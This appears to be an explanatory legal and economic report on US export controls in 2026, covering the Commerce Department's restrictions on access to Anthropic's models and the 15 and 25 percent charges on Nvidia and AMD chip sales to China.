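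Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible and distinguishes between the things the government might have been trying to control. Model weights best fit the definition of technology, and ECCN 4E091 had already classed them that way. A model's answers might also qualify. If Fable wrote working attack code, the code could be information necessary to develop or use controlled software for cyberattacks, and Anthropic would plainly have sent it to the user.

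This theory would support a license requirement for certain answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick instead imposed the requirement on the models by name and did not specify any controlled items that their answers might help someone develop. A translation of a restaurant menu is not controlled technology, yet a foreign user needed a license to get one from Fable. Rozenshtein argues that to justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do so.

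A model might also count as software, and BIS described AI models as "software programs" in the AI Diffusion Rule. The classification matters little for a shipment abroad, since the EAR covers both technology and software. It could determine whether access by a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but excludes object code.

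Harvard Law Review also raises a possible defense for Anthropic. The EAR do not apply to published software, and anyone could sign up for Fable. However, signing up only let people use the model. Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers, so it is hard to argue that it had published the model itself.

### Does a user receive the model?

Even if a model is controlled technology, a foreign person in the United States needs a license only if the developer "releases" it to them. A Fable user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers, where the model processes it, and gets back an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. On that basis, Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to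 treat a prompt and a reply as a release.

The government could respond that a user who asks a model enough questions eventually gets much of what the weights would have provided. In a process called distillation, a competitor can send a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train its own model, which acquires some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this.

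The EAR's treatment of object code weakens that response. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the EAR do not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. Distillation is also laborious, and it produces an imitation of the model without transferring the original weights. The risk of distillation would also give BIS a reason to license bulk querying by companies that build competing models, but much less reason to require a license for an ordinary user's single question.

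For users abroad, the government does not need to prove a deemed export, because the transmission itself crosses a border. But Anthropic sends a customer in Toronto only an answer, while the model stays on the server. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as access to a capability crossing the border without possession of the technology.

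The letter's legal basis was strongest for the small group of foreign employees at Anthropic who work directly with the weights, because showing them the weights is probably a release. Rozenshtein warned that requiring licenses for these employees could keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, which removed the part of the control with the strongest legal basis, but it kept the ban on Fable for the general public.

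### What BIS had said about the cloud

Three advisory opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security also made it harder for the government to license access to AI models as an export. The 2009 opinion placed rented computing capacity outside the Export Administration Regulations, but it concerned providers that did not transfer any controlled software or technology. The customer could still be an exporter if it sent controlled data across a border.

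Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* reports that, in a January 2011 opinion, BIS confirmed that a cloud company does not make a deemed export of its customers' data when it lets a foreign employee maintain the servers. The employee's access to other controlled software or technology could still require a license, so Anthropic could need one to let a foreign engineer open its model weights.

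The opinion of November 13, 2014 is the closest to the Fable case. A company asked BIS about online stores whose customers use an application in the cloud without downloading it. DeButts (2014) summarized the answer for software vendors: letting someone use controlled software only on the vendor's servers does not export the software to that person. That description also fits Fable, except that the controlled item is a model.

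Critics doubted this reasoning long before 2026. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server and gets the same use from it as from a copy on a home computer. If a control is meant to deny someone a capability, the program's location seems a poor reason to allow access.

The opinions have limits too. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that the one they examined was tied to the facts of the request and expressed only BIS's view. BIS had also warned that sending controlled manuals or instructions to a foreign user could be an export. The government might argue that a model differs from the services in these opinions because it can generate the instructions itself. A cloud server processes the customer's own data and returns it, whereas Mythos can return a working exploit for a flaw the customer did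 not know existed. But this distinction again supports controlling particular answers.

Mayer Brown reports that industry has relied widely on all three opinions and that they were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026. Lutnick did not withdraw them when he wrote to Anthropic. A cloud company reading them that month would have concluded it needed no license for the conduct that Anthropic had just stopped under threat of prosecution.

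### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letters. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS needs more authority to control remote access, and Rozenshtein reads the House vote similarly.

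The bill is useful evidence but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has, and a vote in one chamber does not change the law. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence because they record how BIS understood its own powers for 17 years. If enacted, the bill would remove the objection that remote use is not an export, but the government would still have to show that a model is an item subject to the EAR.

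BIS could address that remaining objection by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests using ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it writes a permanent entry. Such a rule could set technical thresholds so that every developer would know which models it covered.

Sanctions law might also be used to control access to models. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers a wider range of transactions than ECRA. But IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. BIS also cannot automatically use the Treasury's powers, because its own come from a different statute.

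The withdrawal of the letter on June 30, a week after a customer's lawsuit challenged it, left the government's reading untested. BIS has not renounced the power it claimed. At the July hearing, Kessler referred to a June executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. He said companies that do not take part now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer deciding whether to volunteer has to consider the risk of a similar letter, even if it believes a court would strike the letter down.

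### Weights, access and chips

A license can attach to a model's weights, to people's access to the model, or to the chips that run it.

| The license attaches to | Event that requires a license | Legal basis | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sending them abroad or releasing them to a foreign person | Strong, if BIS lists them | Users of a model on American servers |
| Access | A foreign person's use of the model | Doubtful without new legislation | Published models that people run themselves |
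| Chips | Shipping them, or changing their user or use abroad | Strong for new shipments | Models on chips that stay in the United States |

Export controls on model weights can indirectly affect access to a model. BIS noted in 2025 that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Copying the weights to a data center in Ireland is an export, even if a customer's later use of the model is not. BIS could therefore require a license for the copy and set conditions on who may use the model there, but it would need a new control because it has deleted 4E091.

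Chip licenses can also let BIS regulate remote access without having to call it an export, as the November rule on foreign data centers does. According to the Federal Register text, the January 2026 rule for H200-class chips requires applicants to list any remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company is.

Neither method would have covered the customer in Toronto who used Fable on a server in Virginia. The weights and the chips both stayed in the United States, so the government could regulate that customer's use only by licensing access to the model.

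## How did the 15 percent and 25 percent arrangements work?

The government asked for money for chip sales to China, but not for the release of Anthropic's models. It never published the terms of the 15 percent arrangement of August 2025. The 25 percent arrangement of January 2026 is based on two public documents, a license rule and a presidential proclamation.

### The deal of August 2025

After the April letter about the H20, Nvidia shipped none of the chips to China for months. Officials began reviewing license applications in late July, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang met President Trump on August 6, and the Commerce Department reportedly started issuing licenses two days later.

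The terms became public on August 10, when *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) reported that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China and AMD would give the same share of its MI308 revenue. The report relied on one unnamed source, but Trump confirmed the deal the next day. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down to 15. His press secretary then said that the Commerce Department was still working out the mechanics and legality.

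Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials were already presenting the deal as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

### What the government left unpublished

On August 27, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 percent. Nvidia wrote in a filing, quoted in Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall*, that the government "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement". Nvidia also warned that a request for a share of its revenue could expose it to litigation.

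The public reports left open whether "revenue" meant the list price or the price after discounts, when a company had to pay, which government account the money went into, and what would happen to a company that shipped the chips but did not pay the government. A regulation would normally settle these points.

Reading the licenses might answer some of these questions, but they are confidential. The Commerce Department reportedly did not write the payment into them. Nvidia described the payment as an expectation, which fits that report, because a company would be unlikely to describe a binding license condition that way. Nvidia (2026) later wrote in its August 2026 quarterly filing that licenses "have already and may in the future" be temporary, impose burdensome conditions "or include financial or economic requirements", but it did not make clear which of these had already happened.

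### Did the companies pay?

Nvidia sold very few H20s under the licenses. It had shipped none by the August 2025 call, when Kress said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the following quarter if political obstacles eased. At 15 percent, the government's share of those sales would have been $300 million to $750 million.

Nvidia's H20 sales came to about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of the company's November 2025 filing. The government's 15 percent share would be $7.5 million. Nvidia wrote in August 2026 that it had been "unable to sell" its H20 inventory, which is consistent with one small batch of sales.

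These are sales figures, and they do not establish that Nvidia paid anything. Without a regulation or a license condition, it is unclear what would have required it to pay.

AMD did more business under its licenses. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was prepared to pay the 15 percent. AMD later reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of the year, and 15 percent of that would be about $58 million. Su's remark is good evidence that AMD took the obligation seriously, but she made it before AMD reported those sales, and it does not confirm that AMD paid.

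Nvidia's main obstacle was the Chinese government, which publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities after members of the US Congress proposed mandatory security features for exported chips. Nvidia denied that it did, but wrote that the questions had discouraged customers. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulators also issued a preliminary finding that selling weaker chips in China, as American export controls required, broke the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

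### From the December announcement to the January documents

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China and that 25 percent would be "paid to" the United States. The government then put the policy into two documents:

- The Commerce Department released the license rule on January 13, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents it as following Trump's announcement.
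- Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on January 14. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposes the 25 percent duty under Section 232, the law on imports that threaten national security.

The rule and the proclamation both took effect on January 15, and neither refers to the other. The rule contains no charge, and the proclamation does not mention China or export licenses. Its stated reason for the duty is that the United States depends on foreign chips, consuming roughly a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufacturing only about 10 percent of the chips it needs.

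Section 232 requires the Commerce Department to investigate before the President can act. The department opened an investigation into semiconductors in April 2025, and the Secretary sent Trump the report on December 22, two weeks after Trump announced the 25 percent arrangement. The Secretary recommended starting with a duty on "a very narrow category" of chips while trade negotiations continued. Broader tariffs would follow in a second phase, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production.

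Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the tariff "essentially implements" Trump's December post, although the tariff is not specific to China. The tariff can do this because the license rule routes chips made in Taiwan through the United States, where the proclamation taxes them on entry.

### The January license conditions

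An applicant that wants case-by-case review must give the Bureau of Industry and Security certifications and supporting data. Some protect American customers, and others concern what happens to the chips in China.

| Subject | What the applicant must certify or supply |
|---|---|
| US sales | Number of units shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States |
| US supply | Exports will not delay any existing or new American order for the company's advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from American users |
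| Volume cap | Computing power exported to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of that shipped for use in the United States |
| Specifications | TPP, memory and interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity, peak power and any changes since launch |
| Prohibited uses | No military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and no access for listed parties |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers with ties to China, Russia or six other places, and the buyer's screening procedures |
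| Trained models | A cloud provider will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission |
| Security | A description of physical security at the buyer's site |
| Testing | The name and address of the independent laboratory in the United States |

For the supply certification, Nvidia must show that the exports will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, including those newer and more powerful than the H200. That could be difficult when supply is short. In August 2026, Nvidia reported "certain supply constraints" on its newer systems.

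BIS measures the volume cap for each product separately and counts from the product's first commercial shipments in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use there, it could export 500,000 to China and Macau. Because the count is cumulative, the allowance does not shrink when American customers switch to newer chips. A chip designed only for China, like the H20, would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero.

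BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the policy by saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### One H200 from Taiwan to Shanghai

1. **Manufacture.** TSMC fabricates the chip in Taiwan. A direct shipment to Shanghai would face the presumption of denial, as would a reexport from another country, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

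2. **License.** Nvidia applies for a license to sell to a named buyer. It can commit to submitting some of the paperwork later, but BIS must have the certifications before the chip leaves the United States.

3. **Import and duty.** The chip enters the United States, and the importer owes 25 percent of its customs value. The duty applies to three tariff codes for computers and their parts, which suit a chip mounted on a module or board. If the H200 arrives inside a server, the importer owes 25 percent of the value of the whole server.

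4. **Testing.** An American laboratory confirms that the chip's performance matches the license application. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time and for any reason.

5. **Export.** Nvidia submits the laboratory's certification to BIS and ships the chip. It does not get the duty back.

6. **Entry into China.** Chinese customs officials decide whether to let the chip in. The American license has no bearing on that decision.

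The refusal of a refund in the fifth step is unusual. An importer that pays duty on goods and then exports them can normally recover most of the money through a refund known as drawback, but clause 6 of the proclamation rules this out. With ordinary drawback, Nvidia could have recovered nearly all of the duty on each chip it sent to China.

Companies also commonly use foreign trade zones to avoid duty on goods that only pass through the country. In these secure sites, companies can hold and process foreign goods, and they owe duty only if the goods enter the American market. The January rule appears to prevent this for the H200, because the testing must take place in the "customs territory of the United States", which normally excludes the zones for duty purposes.

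Nvidia describes the same sequence in its August 2026 filing, saying that the licenses require an inspection in the United States and that "as a result" any H200 shipped under the program is subject to the duty. The company had been unable to pass any of the cost on to its customers.

### Imports that do not pay the duty

Most H200s that enter the United States are meant to stay there, and the proclamation exempts them if the importer brings them in for one of these uses:

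- data centers in the United States;
- repairs or replacements performed in the United States;
- research and development in the United States;
- startups in the United States;
- consumer products outside data centers, such as gaming computers and cars;
- civil industrial uses outside data centers, such as factory robots;
- the American public sector.

Testing before export is not one of the listed uses. The Secretary of Commerce can add other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain or the domestic manufacture of products containing semiconductors.

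Some of the exemptions are narrower than their headings suggest. A site counts as a "U.S. data center" only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work, so a 50-megawatt site would have to qualify under another exemption. A startup is defined as an "emerging growth company" under securities law, generally one with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion.

Mayer Brown points out that the duty also applies to covered chips that pass through the United States on the way to friendly countries. A seller to Germany can avoid it by shipping an H200 directly from Taiwan, but sellers to China do not realistically have that option.

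### How the performance thresholds compare

The two documents use the same formula for TPP and nearly the same definition of memory bandwidth, but they set different limits. The license rule has only ceilings: a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The proclamation covers two narrow bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s;
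- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s.

The H200 falls in the lower band and AMD's MI325X in the upper one. The table compares them with each company's older chip, using the manufacturers' published figures for the main data center versions.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below the license rule's ceilings | In a duty band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
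| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | about 3,350 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI300X | about 20,900 | 5,300 | Yes | No |

The H100 has the same computing power as the H200 but slower memory, which puts it outside the lower band. If BIS licensed an H100 for sale to China, Nvidia could bring it to the United States for testing without paying the 25 percent duty. The H20 is also outside the bands, so the duty did not replace the 15 percent charge on that chip.

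A small mismatch also exists in the other direction, because a chip with a TPP of 21,050 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s would be subject to the duty but too powerful for case-by-case review. The bands appear to have been drawn around two existing products, with a little room on either side.

### A share of revenue and a duty on customs value

The two percentages apply to different amounts. The 15 percent arrangement took a share of what the Chinese customer paid. The 25 percent import duty applies to customs value, which is usually the price paid for the goods when sold for export to the United States.

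Those prices can be far apart for a chip that Nvidia has made in Taiwan and later sells to a company in Shanghai. If customs officials use what Nvidia pays its manufacturers, the value leaves out Nvidia's profit. It also leaves out design work done in the United States, which American law does not add to the value of imports. If they use the price to the Chinese customer, the two amounts are about the same.

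Suppose Nvidia sells an H200 in Shanghai for $30,000. (The price is only an illustration.) A 15 percent share of revenue would be $4,500 whatever the chip cost to make. The duty depends on the customs value:

| Customs value | 25 percent duty | Duty as a share of the $30,000 sale |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $7,500 | 25 percent |
| $18,000 | $4,500 | 15 percent |
| $7,500 | $1,875 | 6.25 percent |

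The lowest value assumes that production costs are a quarter of the selling price, roughly Nvidia's average across all its products. The duty and the earlier revenue share cost Nvidia the same when the customs value is 60 percent of the selling price, since 25 percent of $18,000 equals 15 percent of $30,000. Below 60 percent, the duty costs Nvidia less, despite its higher rate. The government receives 25 percent of the sale, as Trump's post described, only if the customs value equals the selling price.

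The two charges also fall due at different times. A share of revenue is owed only if there is a sale. The importer owes the duty when the chip enters the United States, and cannot recover it through drawback if China later refuses the chip. The duty therefore leaves Nvidia with more of the risk that Beijing will change its mind.

### Sales and China's restrictions

BIS began granting H200 licenses in February 2026. The US government approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Nvidia described the quantities as "small amounts" for specific customers.

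China had started to restrict imports even before the first licenses. In January, Mayer Brown cited reports that Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary. Nvidia took a charge of $0.4 billion for surplus H200 inventory and purchase commitments in the first half of its fiscal year, which ended on July 26. Its shipments of Hopper data center chips to China in the second quarter were less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data center revenue, or under $890 million. (Hopper is the generation of chips that includes the H100, H200 and H20.)

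Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia had assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its forecast for the third quarter, but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the three months to October 25. AsiaOne reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

About 600,000 more chips were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, and $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stored chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

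Nvidia's discussion of the H200 program gives the duty rate but not the amount it paid, which can only be estimated roughly from sales. If all $2.4 billion in sales came from H200s and the customs value equaled the selling price, the duty would be $600 million. At the lowest customs value in the example, it would be $150 million. The total could be lower if the sales included H20s or H100s, which are outside the duty bands. It could be much higher if the chips in Hong Kong had passed through the United States, since the importer would already have owed duty on them. For 600,000 chips, the duty would exceed $1.1 billion even at the lowest customs value.

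### The halt of November 2026

On November 17, Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data center sales out of its next quarterly forecast, Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

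Despite the halt, the January rule still allows case-by-case review, and the duty continues until the President changes or ends it. But a licensed H200 sale also needs China's consent. Nvidia's August forecast was wrong about the next quarter.

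## How does a license with a charge differ from an ordinary export control, a tariff and a sanction?

An H200 sold to China in 2026 needed an export license and incurred an import duty. Different statutes govern the license and the duty, and different agencies administer them. Economic sanctions, which are mainly the Treasury's responsibility, also forbid transactions unless the government licenses them.

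The table compares these three kinds of measure with a license that carries a charge. The tariff column describes duties under Section 232, the kind the government chose for chips. Congress sets most other tariff rates itself, without needing a finding.

| | Ordinary export control | Tariff | Sanction | License with a charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Shipping or releasing a controlled item, or changing its user or use | Bringing goods into the country | Dealing with a listed person, an embargoed country or their property | An export that needs a license, plus a sale (15 percent) or an import (25 percent) |
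| Whom it addresses | Anyone who handles the item, including foreign companies | The importer | Mainly US persons | The license applicant and the importer, in practice Nvidia and AMD |
| Finding required | A risk to national security or foreign policy | Imports threaten to impair national security | An unusual and extraordinary foreign threat, with a declared emergency | None published for the 15 percent; a Section 232 finding for the 25 percent |
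| Is money due? | No | Yes | No, but the holder must freeze blocked property | Yes |
| How it ends | BIS changes the rule, or the license expires | The President ends the duty | OFAC removes the target, or the emergency ends | No published end date for the 15 percent; the President can end the 25 percent duty |
| What a violator faces | Fines, prison, loss of export privileges | The unpaid duty and civil penalties; prison for smuggling | Fines and prison | Export and customs penalties; none published for withholding the 15 percent |

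Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for ECRA, a person who willfully violates export controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Penalties* page gives the fixed amount as $374,474 from January 2025. A company that shipped $10 million of H200s to China without a license could owe $20 million. BIS can also deny a violator's export privileges, which would be worse for a chip designer than the fine because no other business could lawfully take part in an export with it.

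A tariff requires only that the importer pay a charge to bring the goods in. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court called tariffs "different in kind, not degree" from the powers in the main sanctions statute, because they operate directly on domestic importers to raise revenue.

BIS can refuse a license that carries a charge even if the exporter is willing to pay. The government has published no finding that the payment makes a sale to China safer. In the 25 percent arrangement, the license conditions address military risk in China, while the Section 232 finding addresses American dependence on foreign chips.

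Because the January license rule and the duty are legally separate, either could end without the other. If the President ended the duty, Nvidia could still apply for licenses and would owe nothing on the chips. If BIS restored the presumption of denial, the duty would stay in force but would apply to few chips.

### How sanctions work

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers and enforces economic sanctions against foreign governments, companies and individuals. Its best-known tool is blocking, or freezing, property. According to OFAC, anyone in the United States who holds a blocked person's property must freeze it and report it within 10 business days. The owner keeps legal title but cannot sell, move or use the property without permission. "Property" covers bank accounts, ships, contracts, debts and almost anything else of value.

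For example, a shipping company that finds that a blocked person has an interest in a package must keep it. If no blocked person is involved but the package is going to an embargoed country, the company may return it to the sender.

OFAC publishes the names of blocked persons on its Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). Americans may generally not deal with anyone on it, wherever that person is. The block also covers any company in which blocked persons own 50 percent or more, even if OFAC has never named the company. Other sanctions forbid only certain transactions, without freezing anything.

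Some sanctions cover whole territories. In October 2026, OFAC listed Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine as subject to broad bans on trade and other dealings. China is not on that list, so the US government has mainly used export controls to restrict China's access to chips.

Sanctions bind US persons: citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, everyone inside the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. Foreigners must not cause a US person to break the rules. A German company that sells its own machinery to a blocked Russian firm may not have broken any American rule, although OFAC could still sanction the German company. If the company takes payment through a bank in New York, it may have caused the bank to violate sanctions.

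OFAC grants permission in two main forms:

- A **general license** authorizes a type of transaction for everyone who meets its terms, such as humanitarian supplies. Nobody needs to apply, so it works much like a BIS license exception.
- A **specific license** authorizes a named applicant to carry out a particular transaction or series of transactions. OFAC decides each application case by case, as BIS does with an individual license.

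Some activities need neither. Depending on the program, personal communications, donations and ordinary travel may be exempt.

#### The emergency powers behind sanctions

Most sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The President must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad and declare a national emergency over it. He may then block property and regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Each new threat requires a new declaration. The President must report to Congress immediately and at least every six months afterwards.

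IEEPA lets the government take ownership of foreign property only if the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. Blocking property therefore does not itself bring the Treasury any revenue. Violators can owe a civil fine of $250,000, which OFAC adjusts for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum prison term is 20 years, as under ECRA.

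An emergency can last for decades because the President can renew it every year and Congress needs a new law to end it over his objection. The Supreme Court noted in February 2026 that dozens of emergencies were still in force, including the one declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier.

ECRA requires no declared emergency, but export controls have relied on one in the past. From August 2001 until Congress passed ECRA in 2018, presidents kept the EAR in force under IEEPA because the older export statute had lapsed. Exporters dealt with the same agency and much the same rules throughout.

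### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) Entity List names its targets, as a sanctions list does, but restricts only their access to items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organizations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. According to the agency's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the grounds for listing have since grown to include activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. An organization can be listed without having broken any export rule.

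A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, generally decides who goes on the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the regulation requires a reasonable belief that the organization is involved in such activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Adding an organization to the list does not require an emergency.

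Suppose the committee adds a Chinese laboratory to the Entity List and requires a license for everything subject to the EAR. An American supplier would then need a license to send the laboratory even an office printer, and BIS most commonly reviews such applications under a presumption of denial. The listing would not stop the supplier from buying the laboratory's products, or an American bank from handling the laboratory's wire transfers, as long as the bank does not knowingly finance an unlawful export. If OFAC blocked the laboratory instead, the supplier would have to stop dealing with it and the bank would have to freeze the laboratory's money.

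A listing is therefore more like a sanction the more its target needs from the United States. It may cut off an AI company that relies on American chips from its most important supplies, but have little effect on a company with no American suppliers.

BIS and OFAC now also treat ownership differently. OFAC's 50 percent rule is in force, but BIS has suspended its version until January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary half-owned by a listed company can buy some items that its parent cannot, unless it is acting as a front. Cassidy Levy Kent's alert *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* reports that the original suspension followed trade negotiations with China. An export restriction can thus become part of a bargain with a foreign government even when no company pays anything.

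The two systems overlap because BIS requires licenses for exports to many people on the SDN List. But if the listing is the only reason an export needs a BIS license, OFAC's authorization is enough, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS End User Controls on OFAC SDNs* (2024).

An organization can ask in writing to leave the Entity List. The committee has 30 days to review the request, and the restrictions continue until BIS publishes a removal notice.

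### A cap, a price and a 25 percent charge

A license charge depends on a restriction that companies would pay to escape. When the government limits how many chips a company may export, buyers compete for the permitted chips and the price rises. Economists call the resulting gain a rent, meaning income above what the seller needs to stay in the business. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses rent taxes as a way to capture the unusually high returns that large AI developers earn from scarcity or market power.

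In an invented example, a single seller spends $10,000 to make and deliver each chip. With no limit on exports, it earns the most by charging Chinese buyers $22,500 and selling 125,000 chips. Every $1,000 increase in price reduces sales by 10,000 chips. If the government then caps exports at 50,000 chips, the seller can raise the price to $30,000 and still sell all 50,000.

Now add a charge of 25 percent. For simplicity, it applies to the selling price, although the real duty applies to customs value.

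| | No cap | Cap, no charge | Cap and 25 percent charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 125,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Price per chip | $22,500 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Charge per chip | None | None | $7,500 |
| Seller's profit per chip | $12,500 | $20,000 | $12,500 |
| Seller's total profit | $1,562.5 million | $1,000 million | $625 million |
| Government revenue | None | None | $375 million |

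The cap raises the price by $7,500 per chip, and with these numbers the charge takes exactly that amount. The seller still earns less than it would without the cap, because it sells 75,000 fewer chips. But if the government would otherwise refuse every license, the seller is choosing between $625 million and nothing, which explains why a company might agree to a large charge without objecting in public.

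### Who bears the charge

The government collects the money from the seller or importer, but that company may be able to recover it by raising its price. That depends on the price it was already charging and on what alternatives buyers have.

| Situation under the cap | Price before the charge | Price after | Extra cost to buyer | Loss to seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller already charges all that the market will bear | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $7,500 |
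| Seller had kept its old price, and buyers have no alternative | $22,500 | $30,000 | $7,500 | $0 |
| Seller had kept its old price, but an equally good Chinese chip costs $24,000 | $22,500 | $24,000 | $1,500 | $4,500 |

If the price is already $30,000, the seller bears the whole charge even when buyers have no alternative. Raising the price to $32,000 would cut sales to 30,000 chips and the seller's profit to $420 million.

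A seller might keep its old price of $22,500 to preserve good relations with long-term customers. The customers who get chips then receive the scarcity gain, because each chip is worth up to $30,000 to other buyers. Once the charge applies, the seller can raise its price to $30,000, pay the $7,500 charge and keep $22,500 as before, so the buyers bear the whole cost.

The Chinese alternative stops the seller from charging more than $24,000. The 25 percent charge is then $6,000, and the seller bears three quarters of it. If the alternative cost less than about $13,300, the seller would no longer cover its production cost after paying the charge and would leave the market.

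Nvidia could not pass any of the duty on to customers, which is consistent with it already charging as much as it could or with its buyers having other options. The January rule's volume cap may have contributed little to this, since BIS had licensed only small quantities and Beijing was discouraging purchases. Weak demand reduces the extra profit from scarcity that a charge can capture.

Companies that owe the same tax usually share the cost with their customers when no cap limits sales. *Why a Non-Discriminatory Royalty Surcharge Is Not Chip-Neutral* (2026) models two competing makers of modem chips for phones. A uniform tax raises both companies' prices and reduces total output. Under an additional assumption, both prices rise by less than the tax, so profits fall. Nvidia and AMD would have even less room to raise prices in China, where domestic chipmakers do not pay the American charge.

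#### Why selling the licenses might raise nothing

The government could instead have auctioned the right to buy chips. If the seller in the example kept its price at $22,500, a Chinese buyer would pay up to $7,500 for a license. But the seller could raise its price to $30,000, which would make the license worthless.

Krishna (1990), in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, proved that an auction of import quota licenses never raises any revenue if a monopolist can charge different prices in the foreign and domestic markets. Even when traders can move goods between the markets, the auction raises nothing if the quota is close to the free-trade level of imports. *Making Altruism Pay in Auction Quotas* (1990) explores giving the producer part of the license revenue so that it has less reason to raise its price.

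These models concern imports, and Nvidia is not the only maker of AI chips, but they still show an advantage of charging the seller a percentage of the price. The seller cannot eliminate the government's revenue by raising the price, because the government receives 25 cents of each extra dollar.

### How a charge changes incentives

An ordinary license brings the government no money, so officials can refuse it without losing revenue. With a charge, each approval brings in money. In the example, raising the cap from 50,000 to 60,000 chips would lower the price per chip to $29,000 but increase government revenue from $375 million to $435 million. Revenue would keep rising until the cap reached about 108,000 chips, the most the seller would want to sell, so an official who cared only about revenue would more than double the cap.

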